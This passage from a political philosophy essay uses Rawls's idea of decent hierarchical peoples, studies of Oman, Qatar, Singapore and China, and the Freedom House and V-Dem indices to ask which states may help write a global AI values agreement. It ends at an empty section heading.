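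*The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice* (Pogge 2004) argues that Rawls counts only the interests of individuals within a society, but only the interests of peoples between societies. Rawls describes two equally wealthy countries, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later the industrial country is twice as rich, and Rawls thinks it owes the other nothing, because each people made its own choice. Pogge replies that some of those who are worse off because of such choices had no part in them, such as later generations and people at the bottom of a decent hierarchy. Rawls could answer that even those at the bottom belong to a group that the rulers consulted, but people whose delegate was heard and overruled did not make the choice.

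Pogge also complains that Rawls never says which groups are peoples. The Kurds and the Sami live across several states, and it is unclear whether any of those states' governments speaks for them.

Leif Wenar defends the focus on peoples by arguing that Rawls builds principles from ideas already present in the public culture of those who must live under those principles. Global public culture mostly concerns how states should treat each other, and it contains no firm shared idea of all human beings as free and equal citizens. Wenar's reading makes Rawls's method more consistent than Pogge allows. But governments, many of them unelected, did much to create global public culture, so it is an odd place to look for a neutral starting point.

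### What liberal peoples would agree on

The claim that decent peoples would accept the same principles as liberal ones depends on those principles being modest. Pogge and Charles Beitz suspect that Rawls kept them modest on purpose. Only liberal peoples take part in the first international agreement, and all of them value free speech and elections. They could easily have written both into the Law of Peoples, but then Kazanistan could not have accepted it.

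Maffettone replies that liberal peoples do not need to write these rights into an international agreement, since they already guarantee them at home. This reply seems inadequate, because Rawls includes human rights among his eight principles even though he remarks that a society of well-ordered peoples does not need that principle either. Redundancy is therefore not a reason to exclude other principles from the list.

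His other reply is better. Liberal peoples value governing themselves, and each right they turn into an international obligation takes a question away from their own voters. Suppose they all agreed to Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only when they benefit the worst off. A people that later voted for a different economic policy would be breaking the agreement. Similarly, a country that faces repeated terrorism might restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists, and Maffettone thinks its own public should decide whether to do so.

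Liberal peoples therefore have a reason to keep the shared list short that has nothing to do with pleasing Kazanistan. Maffettone presents this as a trade-off and does not insist that Rawls struck the right balance. Some shared rules also limit self-government more than others. A ban on jailing peaceful critics would limit liberal peoples very little.

### Oppression and dissent

Blain Neufeld and Simon Caney argue that a decent people must be oppressive by Rawls's own account. In *Political Liberalism*, his earlier book about how people with different beliefs can share a democracy, Rawls held that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society loyal to one religion or philosophy. Kazanistan has a favoured religion, an idea of justice that draws on that religion, and minorities who do not share it.

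Maffettone answers that a state can limit differences without oppressing anyone, as any state does when it enforces a law that some people reject. To call a use of power oppressive, one needs a standard for its proper use, and critics who apply the liberal standard have already assumed that every society should be liberal. He adds that Rawls was describing what happens under free institutions, where people who can think and speak as they like come to disagree deeply, and that disagreements in a decent society might not go so deep.

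The point about standards is fair, but it shows only that the critics have not yet proved their case. The point about disagreement is harder to accept, since people in Kazanistan may disagree less because they have had fewer chances to hear and voice other views. In that case, the restrictions that the critics object to partly explain the low level of disagreement.

Rawls's short list of human rights makes this worse. He counts Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper, which, as Shang (2021) points out in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, leaves out Article 19, on freedom of opinion and expression, and Article 20, on peaceful assembly and association. Shang is sympathetic to Rawls and argues that a decent society deserves respect largely because its government listens to dissent. But Rawls permits dissent only within the framework of the society's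 common good idea of justice. A Kazanistani teacher could object to a policy through her group's representative, but nothing on the list would clearly protect her if she printed the same objection in a pamphlet. Shang wants a longer list and a clear line between societies that really answer dissent and those that repress it. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, also rejects the short list and Rawls's view that something like Kazanistan is the best we can realistically hope for.

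Shang quotes David Reidy's historical defence of the short list. If equal standing and protection from intervention required a full set of liberal and democratic rights, England and the United States would have had neither at the end of the nineteenth century, when most women there could not vote. Other states could have claimed a right to force them to change. Few people would welcome that result, but Reidy's example supports protection from force better than it supports an equal part in writing norms. Rawls separates the two, since he holds that a benevolent absolutism may defend itself against attack but is not a member of the Society of Peoples.

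Some critics hold that only democracies reliably protect even the short list of rights. Rawls concedes that this may be true, but says he is asking whether we can imagine a decent hierarchical people and whether we should tolerate one if it existed. His argument could therefore be sound even if it applies to no actual government.

### Who may help write shared norms

If the argument succeeds, a people can help to write shared norms without being democratic. Rawls requires less than Pettit originally did, because he requires the government to listen to its people, while Pettit required that they control it. The military council fails Rawls's test as well. Even if it respects human rights, it is at best a benevolent absolutism. To become decent, it would need a regular system for consulting every group, and it would have to answer their objections to the promise of human review before signing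 that promise.

Rawls excludes benevolent absolutisms but gives other societies no way to press them to change. Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, argues that such a state could honour all eight principles, since it is peaceful and respects human rights. Rawls may exclude these states partly because, when rulers deny their people any political role, only the rulers, and not a people, act through the government.

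Huseby would clarify Rawls's position by adding a human right to meaningful political participation, which a consultation hierarchy would satisfy. Benevolent absolutisms would then violate human rights, which could give other societies grounds for sanctions. Reidy reads Rawls as already recognising such a right. Huseby disagrees because Rawls says that benevolent absolutisms honour human rights, although in one place Rawls says only that they honour most of them. The proposal's drawback is that it could expose a peaceful state to sanctions, when the original complaint was only that its ruler cannot speak for a people.

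Outlaw states have no part in writing the norms. Rawls thinks expansionist outlaw states could accept the norms only as a modus vivendi, a bargain they keep while it suits them. Burdened societies are also excluded, though not by choice, until they have decent institutions. Their exclusion is awkward for any norm presented as global.

Even for decent peoples, "co-author" may be too strong a word. In Rawls's sequence, liberal peoples settle the principles first, and decent peoples then find that they can accept them. He says the second step is meant to assure liberals that their foreign policy is also reasonable from a decent nonliberal point of view. Audard notes that some critics find Rawls too relaxed about human rights, while others, such as John Gray and Barry Hindess, find his theory dangerously universalistic. Rawls replies that the content of the principles matters, not their origin,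 and that they require of other societies only what those societies can accept without becoming inferiors. A real negotiation could address the complaint more directly by including decent peoples from the start of drafting.

Including decent hierarchical peoples would limit what the text could contain. An AI values agreement on Rawls's terms could forbid governments to use AI for slavery or mass murder, since these violate rights that every decent people honours. It could not require equal political rights for everyone, though liberal peoples could still promise that to one another. It might also have to leave out some familiar phrases, such as the Universal Declaration's opening statement that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Rawls classes this as a liberal aspiration, not as a human right proper.

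## Which existing states might count as decent

If no real society is a decent hierarchical people, Rawls's case for letting some unelected governments help write shared norms applies to no existing government. His answer to the charge of imposing liberal values also becomes weaker. He relies on decent peoples to show that nonliberal societies could accept his principles, but a theorist can simply stipulate that an imaginary society would accept them. Two scholars have therefore looked for real examples.

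### Doyle's table

In *One world, many peoples*, the political scientist Doyle (2006) listed eight candidates in a table, all in the Near East or North Africa except Bhutan and Nepal. He thought Oman fitted best, and Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and perhaps Bhutan also looked suitable to him. The table had columns for whether each state was peaceful abroad, secured human rights, expected everyone to contribute to a shared effort, and had judges and ministers who believed in the system, with a possible further column for whether members of historically oppressed groups represented those groups.

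Many of the cells in the table were empty. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, points out that the column on shared effort had no entries. The column on officials' belief had three, about fair trials, basic needs and the torture of prisoners, but these do not show what a judge believes. Doyle concluded that decent hierarchical societies exist but are few, small and weak, and that the major non-liberal powers are not among them.

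### Förster's search

Förster wanted to cover every region and define her measures clearly. She accepted that no existing government meets Rawls's ideal, so she looked for "aspiring decent" societies, which generally honour his standards and breach them only in minor and exceptional ways. This seems fair, since real democracies also fall short of their ideal. In a 2023 lecture at the American Academy in Berlin, Doyle asked whether Rawls's liberal peoples exist.

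Förster's coding frame covers political participation and basic human rights. A country must let people participate in at least one of four ways: through elections, parties or associations, institutions such as an advisory council, or complaints made directly to the ruler or his officials. Fully free and fair elections would make the country a democracy, so she also counts limited ones, as long as voters have a choice of candidates and the result has some effect.

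Förster assesses human rights using the four on Rawls's list: life, liberty, property and formal equality. She scores each as granted, limited or not granted, where "limited" means that the government generally honours the right but tolerates exceptional violations. She has most trouble with formal equality, which requires treating like cases alike, because someone has to decide which cases are alike. A court that regards men's and women's testimony as different kinds of evidence could give a man's word twice the weight and still claim to follow the principle. Förster's results depend on accepting this weak reading of formal equality.

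She then narrowed the field in four steps:

1. She removed states that were not autonomous.
2. She removed democracies, including flawed ones, relying mainly on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index.
3. She removed states that failed to grant any one of the four rights.
4. She removed states that had not had a stable system for at least five years.

Bahrain and Kuwait failed on rights because reports of abuse came in every year and the authorities rarely punished anyone. Of the nine remaining states, three met her criteria: Oman, Qatar and Singapore. The table gives her main findings for 2000 to 2009 on these three and four others she discusses in detail.

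| State | How people could take part | What counted against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Elected advisory council; the sultan toured the country to hear concerns | Discrimination in practice; limits on religious practice | Qualified, with deficits |
| Qatar | Elected municipal council; public debates | Unequal inheritance for women; abuse of foreign workers | Qualified, with deficits |
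| Singapore | Elected parliament under one dominant party | Caning; obstacles to the opposition; bans on some religious groups | Qualified |
| Brunei | Village councils; four councils advising the sultan | Women and stateless people could not own property | Rejected for now |
| Samoa | Elected parliament; village government | Only heads of extended families could stand; poverty | Nearly qualified |
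| Tonga | Public elected nine members of parliament, as many as 33 nobles did | Women could not own land; nobles had large privileges | Nearly qualified |
| Bhutan | First parliamentary elections in 2007 and 2008 | The system was changing throughout the decade | Excluded as unstable |

Of the rejected states, Brunei has the institutions most like Kazanistan's. Villagers could elect a council by secret ballot, and the council took their concerns to a minister. But the sultan had ruled under emergency law since 1962, and despite consulting villagers, the country did not meet the criteria for property and formal equality.

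### What the coding frame leaves out

Förster checked whether states were peaceful separately from her coding, because she regards peace abroad as a result of decent institutions at home. She found that Oman, Qatar and Singapore had settled their border disputes by agreement or by accepting an international court's judgement.

She also dropped Rawls's requirement that officials sincerely believe the law serves the common good, because she could find no way to measure sincerity. She assumed instead that respect for human rights is the best available sign of it. She rejected judicial independence as a measure because a judge can be independent and cynical, and corruption because it may come from low pay or custom. In Tonga, for example, people traditionally bring a gift when they ask for something.

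Rawls used sincerity and the duty to answer objections to distinguish real consultation from a show of it. A sultan who listens to petitions on tour meets Förster's criterion of access even if he never explains a refusal. Her three states therefore passed an easier test than Rawls's. It is easier in the respect that matters most for an agreement about values, because a government that does not have to answer its people can easily misstate what they think.

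### Oman, Qatar and Singapore since 2009

Förster's newest data are now about seventeen years old, and the three states have moved in different directions.

In 2011 young Omanis protested about unemployment and then about politics. The police used tear gas and rubber bullets, and several people died. Förster reports that the sultan then raised the minimum wage, promised 50,000 jobs and let the advisory council propose laws and question ministers. This resembles the response to dissent that Rawls had in mind, though it came only after people had died. Oman has since tightened its limits on dissent. Political parties remain illegal, and although Omanis can complain about roads or schools, the 2018 penal code threatens prison for anyone who publicly challenges the sultan's rights and prerogatives.

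Qatar's case has weakened the most. Förster expected an elected Advisory Council to bring the country closer to a consultation hierarchy, and in 2021 Qataris elected 30 of its 45 members. But the election law barred some citizens from voting because of their ancestry. Members of a large tribe protested, and two lawyers who had objected received life sentences in 2022. In a 2024 referendum, voters approved a return to a fully appointed council. Qatar has made it easier for foreign workers to change jobs and leave the country, which improves its record on liberty. But it now looks more like Rawls's benevolent absolutism than a decent people, and even "benevolent" is too favorable a description given the life sentences.

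Singapore has the strongest claim. It holds regular elections, and in 2025 the opposition won 10 of the 97 elected seats. The government canes and hangs people, and a 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. Rawls's short list of human rights does not clearly rule out the death penalty, and most of Singapore's restrictions fall on freedoms of speech and assembly, which he left off the list. But Singapore is also the least like Kazanistan of the three. Its people vote as individuals, and its main defect is that elections are tilted towards one party, so some would call it a flawed democracy rather than a decent hierarchical people.

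### The argument that China could become decent

None of these states could make an AI agreement global by joining it. China could do far more to extend an agreement's reach, and several philosophers have asked whether it might count as decent. Angle (2005) argues in *Decent Democratic Centralism* that a reformed version of China's official system might be legitimate both by the standards of Chinese political theory and by Rawls's standard of decency.

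Under democratic centralism, which comes from Lenin, party members discuss a question openly and then all carry out whatever the party decides. Salmenkari, in *Theoretical Implications of Democratic Centralism*, explains that the Chinese version added the "mass line", in which officials gather the views of ordinary people, turn them into policy and adjust the policy as people respond. In theory, this is close to Rawls's consultation hierarchy. But the practice developed among guerrillas who depended on villagers to survive, and Salmenkari cites research which found that popular influence faded once the party had a monopoly on power. The party then had less reason to listen to villagers because it no longer needed their goodwill.

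Others base a similar hope on Confucianism. The political philosopher Joseph Chan has developed a Confucian political theory for modern China, in which government exists to help people live good lives. A China built on such ideas might accept Rawls's duty to assist burdened societies while rejecting any rule that redistributed wealth globally. A Chinese tradition could therefore support the Law of Peoples for its own reasons, but this argument, like Angle's, is about a China that does not yet exist.

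### China as it is

The criteria give mixed results for China today. On peacefulness, China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it pursues most of its aims through trade and diplomacy. But it has rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea and will not rule out using force against Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as an internal matter, and Rawls gives little guidance on whether it is, because, as Pogge complained, he never says which groups are peoples.

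China's record on human rights is extremely uneven. It has done very well on subsistence, but in Xinjiang the authorities detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that this arbitrary and discriminatory detention may constitute crimes against humanity. The Chinese government replied that the camps were vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism and that everyone in them had completed the course. Rawls's criterion covers everyone, so a government cannot make up for persecuting one group by feeding the rest. If the UN office is right, China fails this criterion and counts as an outlaw state in Rawls's scheme.

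China's strongest claim to decency is its use of consultation. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, by He and Warren, describes a system in which leaders keep the power to decide but let discussion influence their decisions, and rely on that discussion to make the decisions legitimate. It adds that the ruling party has no apparent interest in democratising the regime itself. *Building Whole-Process People's Democracy in China*, a sympathetic account from Progressive International, gives the example of Minzhu Village, where officials asked residents what they needed before, during and after a redevelopment. The neighbourhood got a canteen, a modernised farmers' market and a cleaner stream. There is no reason to think this consultation was a sham, and many councils in democracies do worse.

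But complaints about canteens are an easy case, because they don't threaten the party. Chinese workers may not form a union outside the official federation, which answers to the party, so they have no independent body to speak for them. Salmenkari notes that the party has tolerated channels outside its own ranks as long as they cooperate with it and do not challenge it. A Uyghur assembly that could object to the detentions and get a reasoned reply would be a much better sign of decency than village meetings.

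The gap is widest in the treatment of dissent. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, so the protests may well have had an effect. But the police also detained protesters, and the government did not acknowledge that their objection deserved an answer. In 2023 a court sentenced the legal activist Xu Zhiyong to fourteen years in prison for subversion. He had campaigned for constitutional government and met other activists to discuss it. Xu was largely asking the state to keep to its own constitution, which promises free speech, so he was hardly rejecting his society's idea of justice.

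Sincerity is the hardest criterion to judge. Chinese officials defend their system in public at length, as Rawls requires, and many probably mean what they say. But their defence is only weak evidence of good faith when the critics best placed to answer it are in prison.

### Whole-process people's democracy

The Chinese government says that China is a democracy, rather than asking for recognition as a decent non-democracy. It calls its system "whole-process people's democracy" because people are supposed to have a say at every stage of making and carrying out policy. A 2021 government white paper contrasts this with countries where people matter only on voting day.

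Sinification's *Why Chinese Democracy is Better than Western Democracy* translates a defence of this view by Yan Yilong, a professor at Tsinghua University. Yan distinguishes the substance of a thing from the forms it comes in. A car has to be a means of transport with something to drive it and something to steer it, but it may have any shape or brand. The substance of democracy, in his view, is that the people are masters of their own house, and elections, lotteries and consultation are different forms of it. His argument can be put like this:

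1. A country is a democracy if power is in the people's hands and serves the people.
2. Elections are only one way to achieve this, and consultation is another.
3. China achieves it through consultation.
4. So China is a democracy.

The second premise is partly right. Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lottery, and few people deny that it was a democracy for those it counted as citizens. But an Athenian chosen by lot held the office and made decisions, whereas someone whom officials consult only has influence, and He and Warren's description of China depends on that difference. Chinese consultation might show that power serves the people, but Yan's own definition also requires that the people hold power, and consultation does not give it to them.

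The claim still matters for negotiations, because Rawls's hope that respect will encourage reform depends on the other side feeling respected. Beijing may not feel respected if democracies accept it as a tolerable exception to a rule it says it already follows.

### Russia and Saudi Arabia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes it an outlaw state in Rawls's scheme, even though it holds elections.

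Saudi Arabia looks more like Kazanistan on paper, with an official religion, an old practice of petitioning the ruler and an appointed consultative council. Doyle included it in his tests. But Steinberg (2026), in *A Fourth Saudi State*, writes that Crown Prince Muhammad bin Salman has centralised decision-making in his own hands, and that authoritarianism under him is far more radical and uncompromising than before 2015. The country report of the BTI, a German index of political and economic change, records mass arrests and executions of dissidents. In 2016 the government executed Nimr al-Nimr, a Shi'ite cleric who had called for political reform and the rights of the Shi'ite minority. In Kazanistan, as Rawls imagined it, someone in al-Nimr's position would have a seat in an assembly and a right to a reply.

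### Whether Kazanistan resembles any real institutions

The search may have found so little because Rawls did not model Kazanistan on a real country. *Islam, Rawls, and the Disciplinary Limits of Late Twentieth-Century Liberal Philosophy* (Idris 2020) traces Kazanistan's origins through Rawls's drafts and letters. In 1992 Doyle advised Rawls to call such societies "civilized autocracies". Rawls later read a few texts on Islam, including newspaper articles and a chapter by the historian Roy Mottahedeh on consultation in the Islamic Middle East of the ninth to eleventh centuries. He invented Kazanistan only in March 1998, during his final revisions. Idris objects that Rawls took ideas about Islam from a narrow and politically charged set of sources and presented the result as a timeless ideal.

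In *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West*, El Amine (2021) argues that Rawls idealises the existing institutions of modern states when he writes about liberal democracy, but starts from Islamic values and adds institutions to suit them when he writes about Kazanistan, his imagined decent society. El Amine thinks this difference hides a contradiction. Rawls assumes that Kazanistan has a modern state, a diverse population and a place in the international system, and he uses these same features to explain why Western societies became liberal. If his explanation is right, they should also push Kazanistan towards liberalism, and a stable decent society is impossible.

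"Impossible" is probably too strong. Societies with similar institutions can have different histories, and Singapore has kept much the same system for six decades. But other cases suggest that the middle ground is hard to maintain. Bhutan moved from monarchy to elections, as El Amine's argument would predict, though her argument does not explain why Qatar moved in the opposite direction. These are only two small countries, and each had its own reasons for changing.

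### If only small states qualify

Even on a generous reading that counts Singapore, Oman and Qatar as decent, an AI values agreement open to liberal and decent peoples would have almost the same membership as one open to democracies alone. The three states together have about fourteen million people, roughly one per cent of China's population. The agreement would exclude China, the most important AI power among the authoritarian states, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which has invested heavily in AI. The Emirates were among Förster's last nine candidates but did not meet her criteria.

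Size may be part of the explanation. Förster remarks that consultation, especially where people can speak directly to the ruler, suits countries with small territories and populations. Salmenkari reports that the political scientist John Bryan Starr thought China's leaders lost touch with the masses partly because the organisation had become so large. China is too big for anyone to tour it and listen to everyone, whereas a sultan can tour Oman in a year. If a large country needs elections to do what meetings can do in a small one, Angle's reformed China would be harder to achieve than it sounds.

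Förster already allows minor and exceptional violations, but China's mass detention is neither. A standard low enough for China to pass would no longer distinguish a decent people from an outlaw state. Anyone who wants China to help write global AI values therefore needs a different reason, such as the number of people its AI systems affect or the chance that taking part will change how it behaves.

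Decency can still be a useful demand. To meet it, the Chinese government would have to end the persecution in Xinjiang, stop jailing peaceful critics and answer their objections in public, but it would not have to hold competitive elections. It therefore could not easily dismiss the demand as an order to copy Western democracy.

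## Sorting regimes by type, and whether democracies pass the same tests

A rule that lets Singapore help write AI values but excludes China needs a way to classify states, and so does a rule that admits only democracies. *Classifying states* (2017), an article on the ethics of foreign policy, examines whether such classification can be justified. Its main example is Rawls's five types, but the difficulties it raises apply to any scheme that treats states differently by type.

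Governments already sort each other, though not very consistently. US administrations have tended to call a state "rogue" if it sought weapons of mass destruction, was involved in terrorism, posed a military threat or defied international norms. India and Pakistan developed nuclear weapons in violation of those norms, yet the US has not officially treated either as a rogue.

### Two problems with types

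Most types have several criteria, and a state can meet some and fail others. *Classifying states* calls this the completeness problem. Morocco is peaceful but corrupt. The United States is a democracy that often uses force abroad without international authorisation. If a type requires both good government at home and good behaviour abroad, it is unclear where to put either country.

States also meet a single criterion to different degrees (the gradation problem). The United States protects most constitutional rights, but it does not guarantee subsistence to everyone, and money gives some citizens much more political influence than others. Black Americans gained the vote and protection from racist violence gradually, so there was probably no single moment when the country became a full liberal democracy.

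One solution is to rank the criteria and let the most important ones decide. A state might count as rogue if it seeks weapons of mass destruction or supports terrorism, or if it meets any three of the four conditions. But ranking creates bad incentives. Suppose a government has a small border dispute and a fairly free press, and the criteria give more weight to border disputes than to press freedom. It could settle the dispute, crack down on the press and end up with better standing than before. Similarly, a rule for AI talks that ranked mass detention far above censorship would reward a government for closing its detention camps, even if it shut down newspapers in the same month. Anyone who supports such a rule should recognize this trade-off, which some people would accept.

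Another option is to judge a government separately in each policy area. Democracies could work with China on testing dangerous AI models while keeping it out of a text on rights, much as European countries have traded with Iran while opposing its security policy. *Classifying states* warns that this leads to "schizophrenic" diplomacy, because officials find it hard to cooperate sincerely with a foreign power that condemned them in the previous meeting. A government that can secure good trade relations just by following trade rules also has little reason to improve anything else.

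The gradation problem needs a different solution, which is to treat each type as an ideal and ask how close a state comes to it. One could start with clear cases of liberal democracy, such as the Scandinavian countries, compare Britain and France with them, and then move on to harder cases. One could also consider where a state is heading and what holds it back. Ukraine, for example, cannot hold national elections at the moment because Russia has invaded and the Ukrainian constitution forbids them under martial law, a very different reason from a dictator's. But the method relies heavily on judgement, so two governments could apply it honestly and produce different lists.

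Förster's category of "aspiring decent" societies is one such attempt. One of the 2017 article's two authors doubts that anyone can make the general approach work, and the other is cautiously optimistic.

### How Freedom House and V-Dem build their measures

A group of states could avoid making these judgements itself by relying on a published index. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), from the Washington pro-democracy organisation Freedom House, scores 195 countries and 13 territories from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators derived from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A country can earn up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Freedom House gives the two totals equal weight when it decides whether the country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Outside analysts assess each country, and advisers and regional specialists check their conclusions, as Global Democracy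 Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026) explains. The scores reflect the freedom people have in practice, so a country can lose points because of what an armed group does.

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project with its institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, 61 per cent of whom were born or live in the main country they assess. They help to measure over 600 features of political life, and V-Dem combines these into indices that run from 0 to 1, with a margin of error. The electoral index covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials hold power, and freedom of expression and association. The liberal index adds checks on the government by parliament and the courts, civil liberties and equality before the law. With these data, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026),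 in *Democracy Report 2026*, sort countries into four classes:

- **Closed autocracy:** there are no multiparty elections for the executive.
- **Electoral autocracy:** there are such elections, but they are not free and fair enough, or people lack sufficient freedom of expression and association.
- **Electoral democracy:** multiparty elections are free and fair, and people have these freedoms to a satisfactory degree.
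- **Liberal democracy:** parliament and the courts also constrain the executive, and the law protects civil liberties and treats people equally.

The 2026 editions of both reports cover events up to the end of 2025.

| State | Freedom House score, 2005 | Freedom House score, 2025 | Freedom House status | V-Dem class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 81 | Free | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal |
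| Hungary | 93 | 65 | Partly Free | Electoral autocracy |
| India | 76 | 62 | Partly Free | Electoral autocracy |

The two reports differ most in tone on the United States. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over fifty years. Its score on the liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, largely because Congress stopped holding the president to account, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. The fall could have been larger, but V-Dem rescores elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still relies on the 2024 election. Freedom House took off three points and kept the country in its top category. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports that the US score of 81 is its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002.

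V-Dem and Freedom House also differ widely on how many people live under each type of regime. Nord and colleagues, reporting V-Dem's figures, put 74 per cent of people in autocracies, including 46 per cent in electoral autocracies and 28 per cent in closed ones. Only 7 per cent live in liberal democracies. Freedom House puts 40 per cent of people in Not Free countries, 39 per cent in Partly Free ones and 21 per cent in Free ones. V-Dem's figures therefore support the claim that most people live under authoritarian rule, but Freedom House's support it only if many of the Partly Free countries count as authoritarian.

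### India on both sides of the line

India hosted the New Delhi summit, and whether it counts as authoritarian depends on the index and the cut-off. A group that excluded every autocracy on V-Dem's list would exclude India. A group that used Freedom House's ratings would admit India if it barred only Not Free countries, but not if it required a Free rating. A group that used V-Dem's data but accepted any state with multiparty elections for its executive would admit India, along with Russia and Iran, which V-Dem puts in the same class.

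India has about 1.44 billion people, roughly 18 per cent of the world's population. If V-Dem reclassified India alone as a democracy, the share of humanity living under autocracy would fall from 74 per cent to about 56 per cent.

Rankings also depend on how political rights and civil liberties are weighted. Hungary's total from Freedom House is three points higher than India's. In the Freedom House country table, India has 31 of the 40 points for political rights and Hungary has 24, while Hungary has 41 of the 60 points for civil liberties and India has 31. Converting each part to a percentage and averaging the two puts India slightly ahead, by 64.6 to 64.2. This is an example of the completeness problem. Political rights seem more relevant to whether a government speaks for its people, which favours India, but people also need civil liberties to find out what their government is doing and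 to object to it.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object to putting so much weight on classes. In a commentary included in Nord and colleagues' report, they stand by the data but call the break points between classes "arbitrary". They point out that two countries in the same class may be quite dissimilar, and two in different classes quite similar. Nord and colleagues allow for some of this by marking 21 countries as too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to place with confidence. The number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95, with 87 as the best estimate. Albania, which signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in June, is one of the 21. Georgia, which also signed, is classed as an electoral autocracy and is not one of them.

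### The symmetry objection

The symmetry objection is that any test strict enough to exclude authoritarian states also excludes some democracies, or that people apply the test selectively. It comes in three forms, and an answer to one may not work against the others.

**Democracies also fail to represent people.**

1. A government may help write values for people only if it is entitled to speak for them.
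2. Democratic governments help write AI values for many people for whom they are not entitled to speak.
3. So a rule that excludes authoritarian governments on this ground must exclude democratic ones too.

The second premise covers several groups. A minority may lose every vote on how the police use face recognition, even if the technology misidentifies its members most often. Few voters choose a government for its views on AI, so the majority has hardly given a mandate either. And a nurse in Nairobi may use an American AI system every day with no say in American elections.

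A democrat can reply that the minority may still protest, go to court and look for allies, and that voters who dislike an AI policy can make it an issue at the next election. This doesn't help the Kenyan nurse, because the US government is no more accountable to her than the Chinese government is. But her case is a reason to give Kenya's government a seat, or to consult Kenyans directly. It doesn't strengthen the Chinese government's claim to speak for her, or for anyone in China. This form of the objection therefore weakens the claim that democracies can write values for the whole world more than it weakens the claim that authoritarian governments lack the standing to do so.

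**Democracies backslide.**

1. A rule that admits states because they are democracies must exclude them when they cease to be democracies.
2. Some of the states it admits will cease to be democracies.
3. The other members will be reluctant to expel them, especially if they are powerful.
4. So the rule will in practice be more lenient towards members than towards outsiders.

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that are becoming less democratic, with 41 per cent of the world's population. Britain, Italy and the United States are among them. But most declines weaken a democracy without ending it. Freedom House reports that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 were still Free twenty years later.

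The third premise is harder to answer. The European Union began proceedings against Hungary in 2018 over threats to the EU's founding values, but it never suspended the country's voting rights while Viktor Orbán was prime minister. A fixed review date and a published threshold would make such leniency more embarrassing but could not prevent it. The problem is also smaller for a single declaration than for a permanent body, because if a government was entitled to speak for its people when it endorsed a text, the endorsement still stands if the government later becomes autocratic.

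**The classifiers are interested parties.**

1. A test is fair only if those who apply it treat friends and rivals alike.
2. Governments would apply this one, and they gain by admitting friends and excluding rivals.
3. So the test is unlikely to be fair.

The history of the word "rogue" supports the second premise. Using an independent index would help, but it would not remove the suspicion. In *Was Hungary a Democracy All Along?*, the political philosopher Kapelner (2026) points out that every index rests on prior assumptions about what counts as a democracy. A defender of Orbán can therefore say that the people who make the indices are biased towards liberal democracy. *Classifying states* cites research on ideological influences in Freedom House's rankings. A critic will also notice that V-Dem's institute is Swedish and that its ranking puts Denmark, Sweden and Norway at the top.

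That is weak evidence of bias, since most people would expect those countries to do well. Freedom House, an American organisation, has lowered the United States' score by 12 points since 2005, which it would be unlikely to do if it served American interests. These organisations appear to be more even-handed than foreign ministries. But *Classifying states* notes that, officially, such indices only summarise data. If a seat at AI negotiations depended on a few points, governments would have a strong motive to pressure the experts. Even a biased rating can be correct, though, and a rival's interest in calling China undemocratic does not make China democratic.

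### Whether removable rulers make a difference in kind

The most common reply to the symmetry objection is that democracies fail in a different way, because their citizens can remove the people responsible. This fits Pettit's view that a government represents people only if they control it. Hungary is a recent test case for this distinction.

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán, who had governed Hungary for sixteen years. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reported that he conceded. V-Dem had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy a month earlier. The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels’ False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) argued that the result proved this label had been wrong all along, because the label implied that Orbán could not lose.

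Electoral autocracies can lose elections. Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) describes a government that held regular, competitive elections but kept changing the rules in its own favour. An opposition that is strong and united enough can defeat such a government, and the rules may even help it. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reports that Tisza won 53 per cent of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats under a system that rewards the largest party. Kapelner argues that the result is consistent with Orbán's Hungary being either an imperfect democracy or an autocracy. Voters can remove the leaders of an imperfect democracy, but autocracies also fall, and Orbán faced an exceptionally charismatic challenger after years of economic trouble.

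Kapelner thinks more data would not settle the matter, because calling a country a democracy is partly a claim about which values its system realises. Hungary did quite well if the point of democracy is only that power changes hands peacefully, but it failed badly if the point is to disperse power, as the political theorist Samuel Bagg holds. For an AI values agreement, the relevant value is presumably accountability. Hungarians had some of it, since they could remove their government, though doing so took much more effort than it would have in a fair system.

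The ability to remove rulers is therefore a matter of degree wherever an opposition could conceivably win an election. It is a difference in kind only where elections cannot remove the rulers at all, as in China, where no majority, however large, could vote the Communist Party out of office. The reply works well against closed autocracies, where 28 per cent of people live, and much less well against electoral autocracies, where 46 per cent live. The larger group includes both Hungary under Orbán and Russia, whose president has been in control for over two decades and would not tolerate a real challenger.

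### Whether a flawed test may still be the best one

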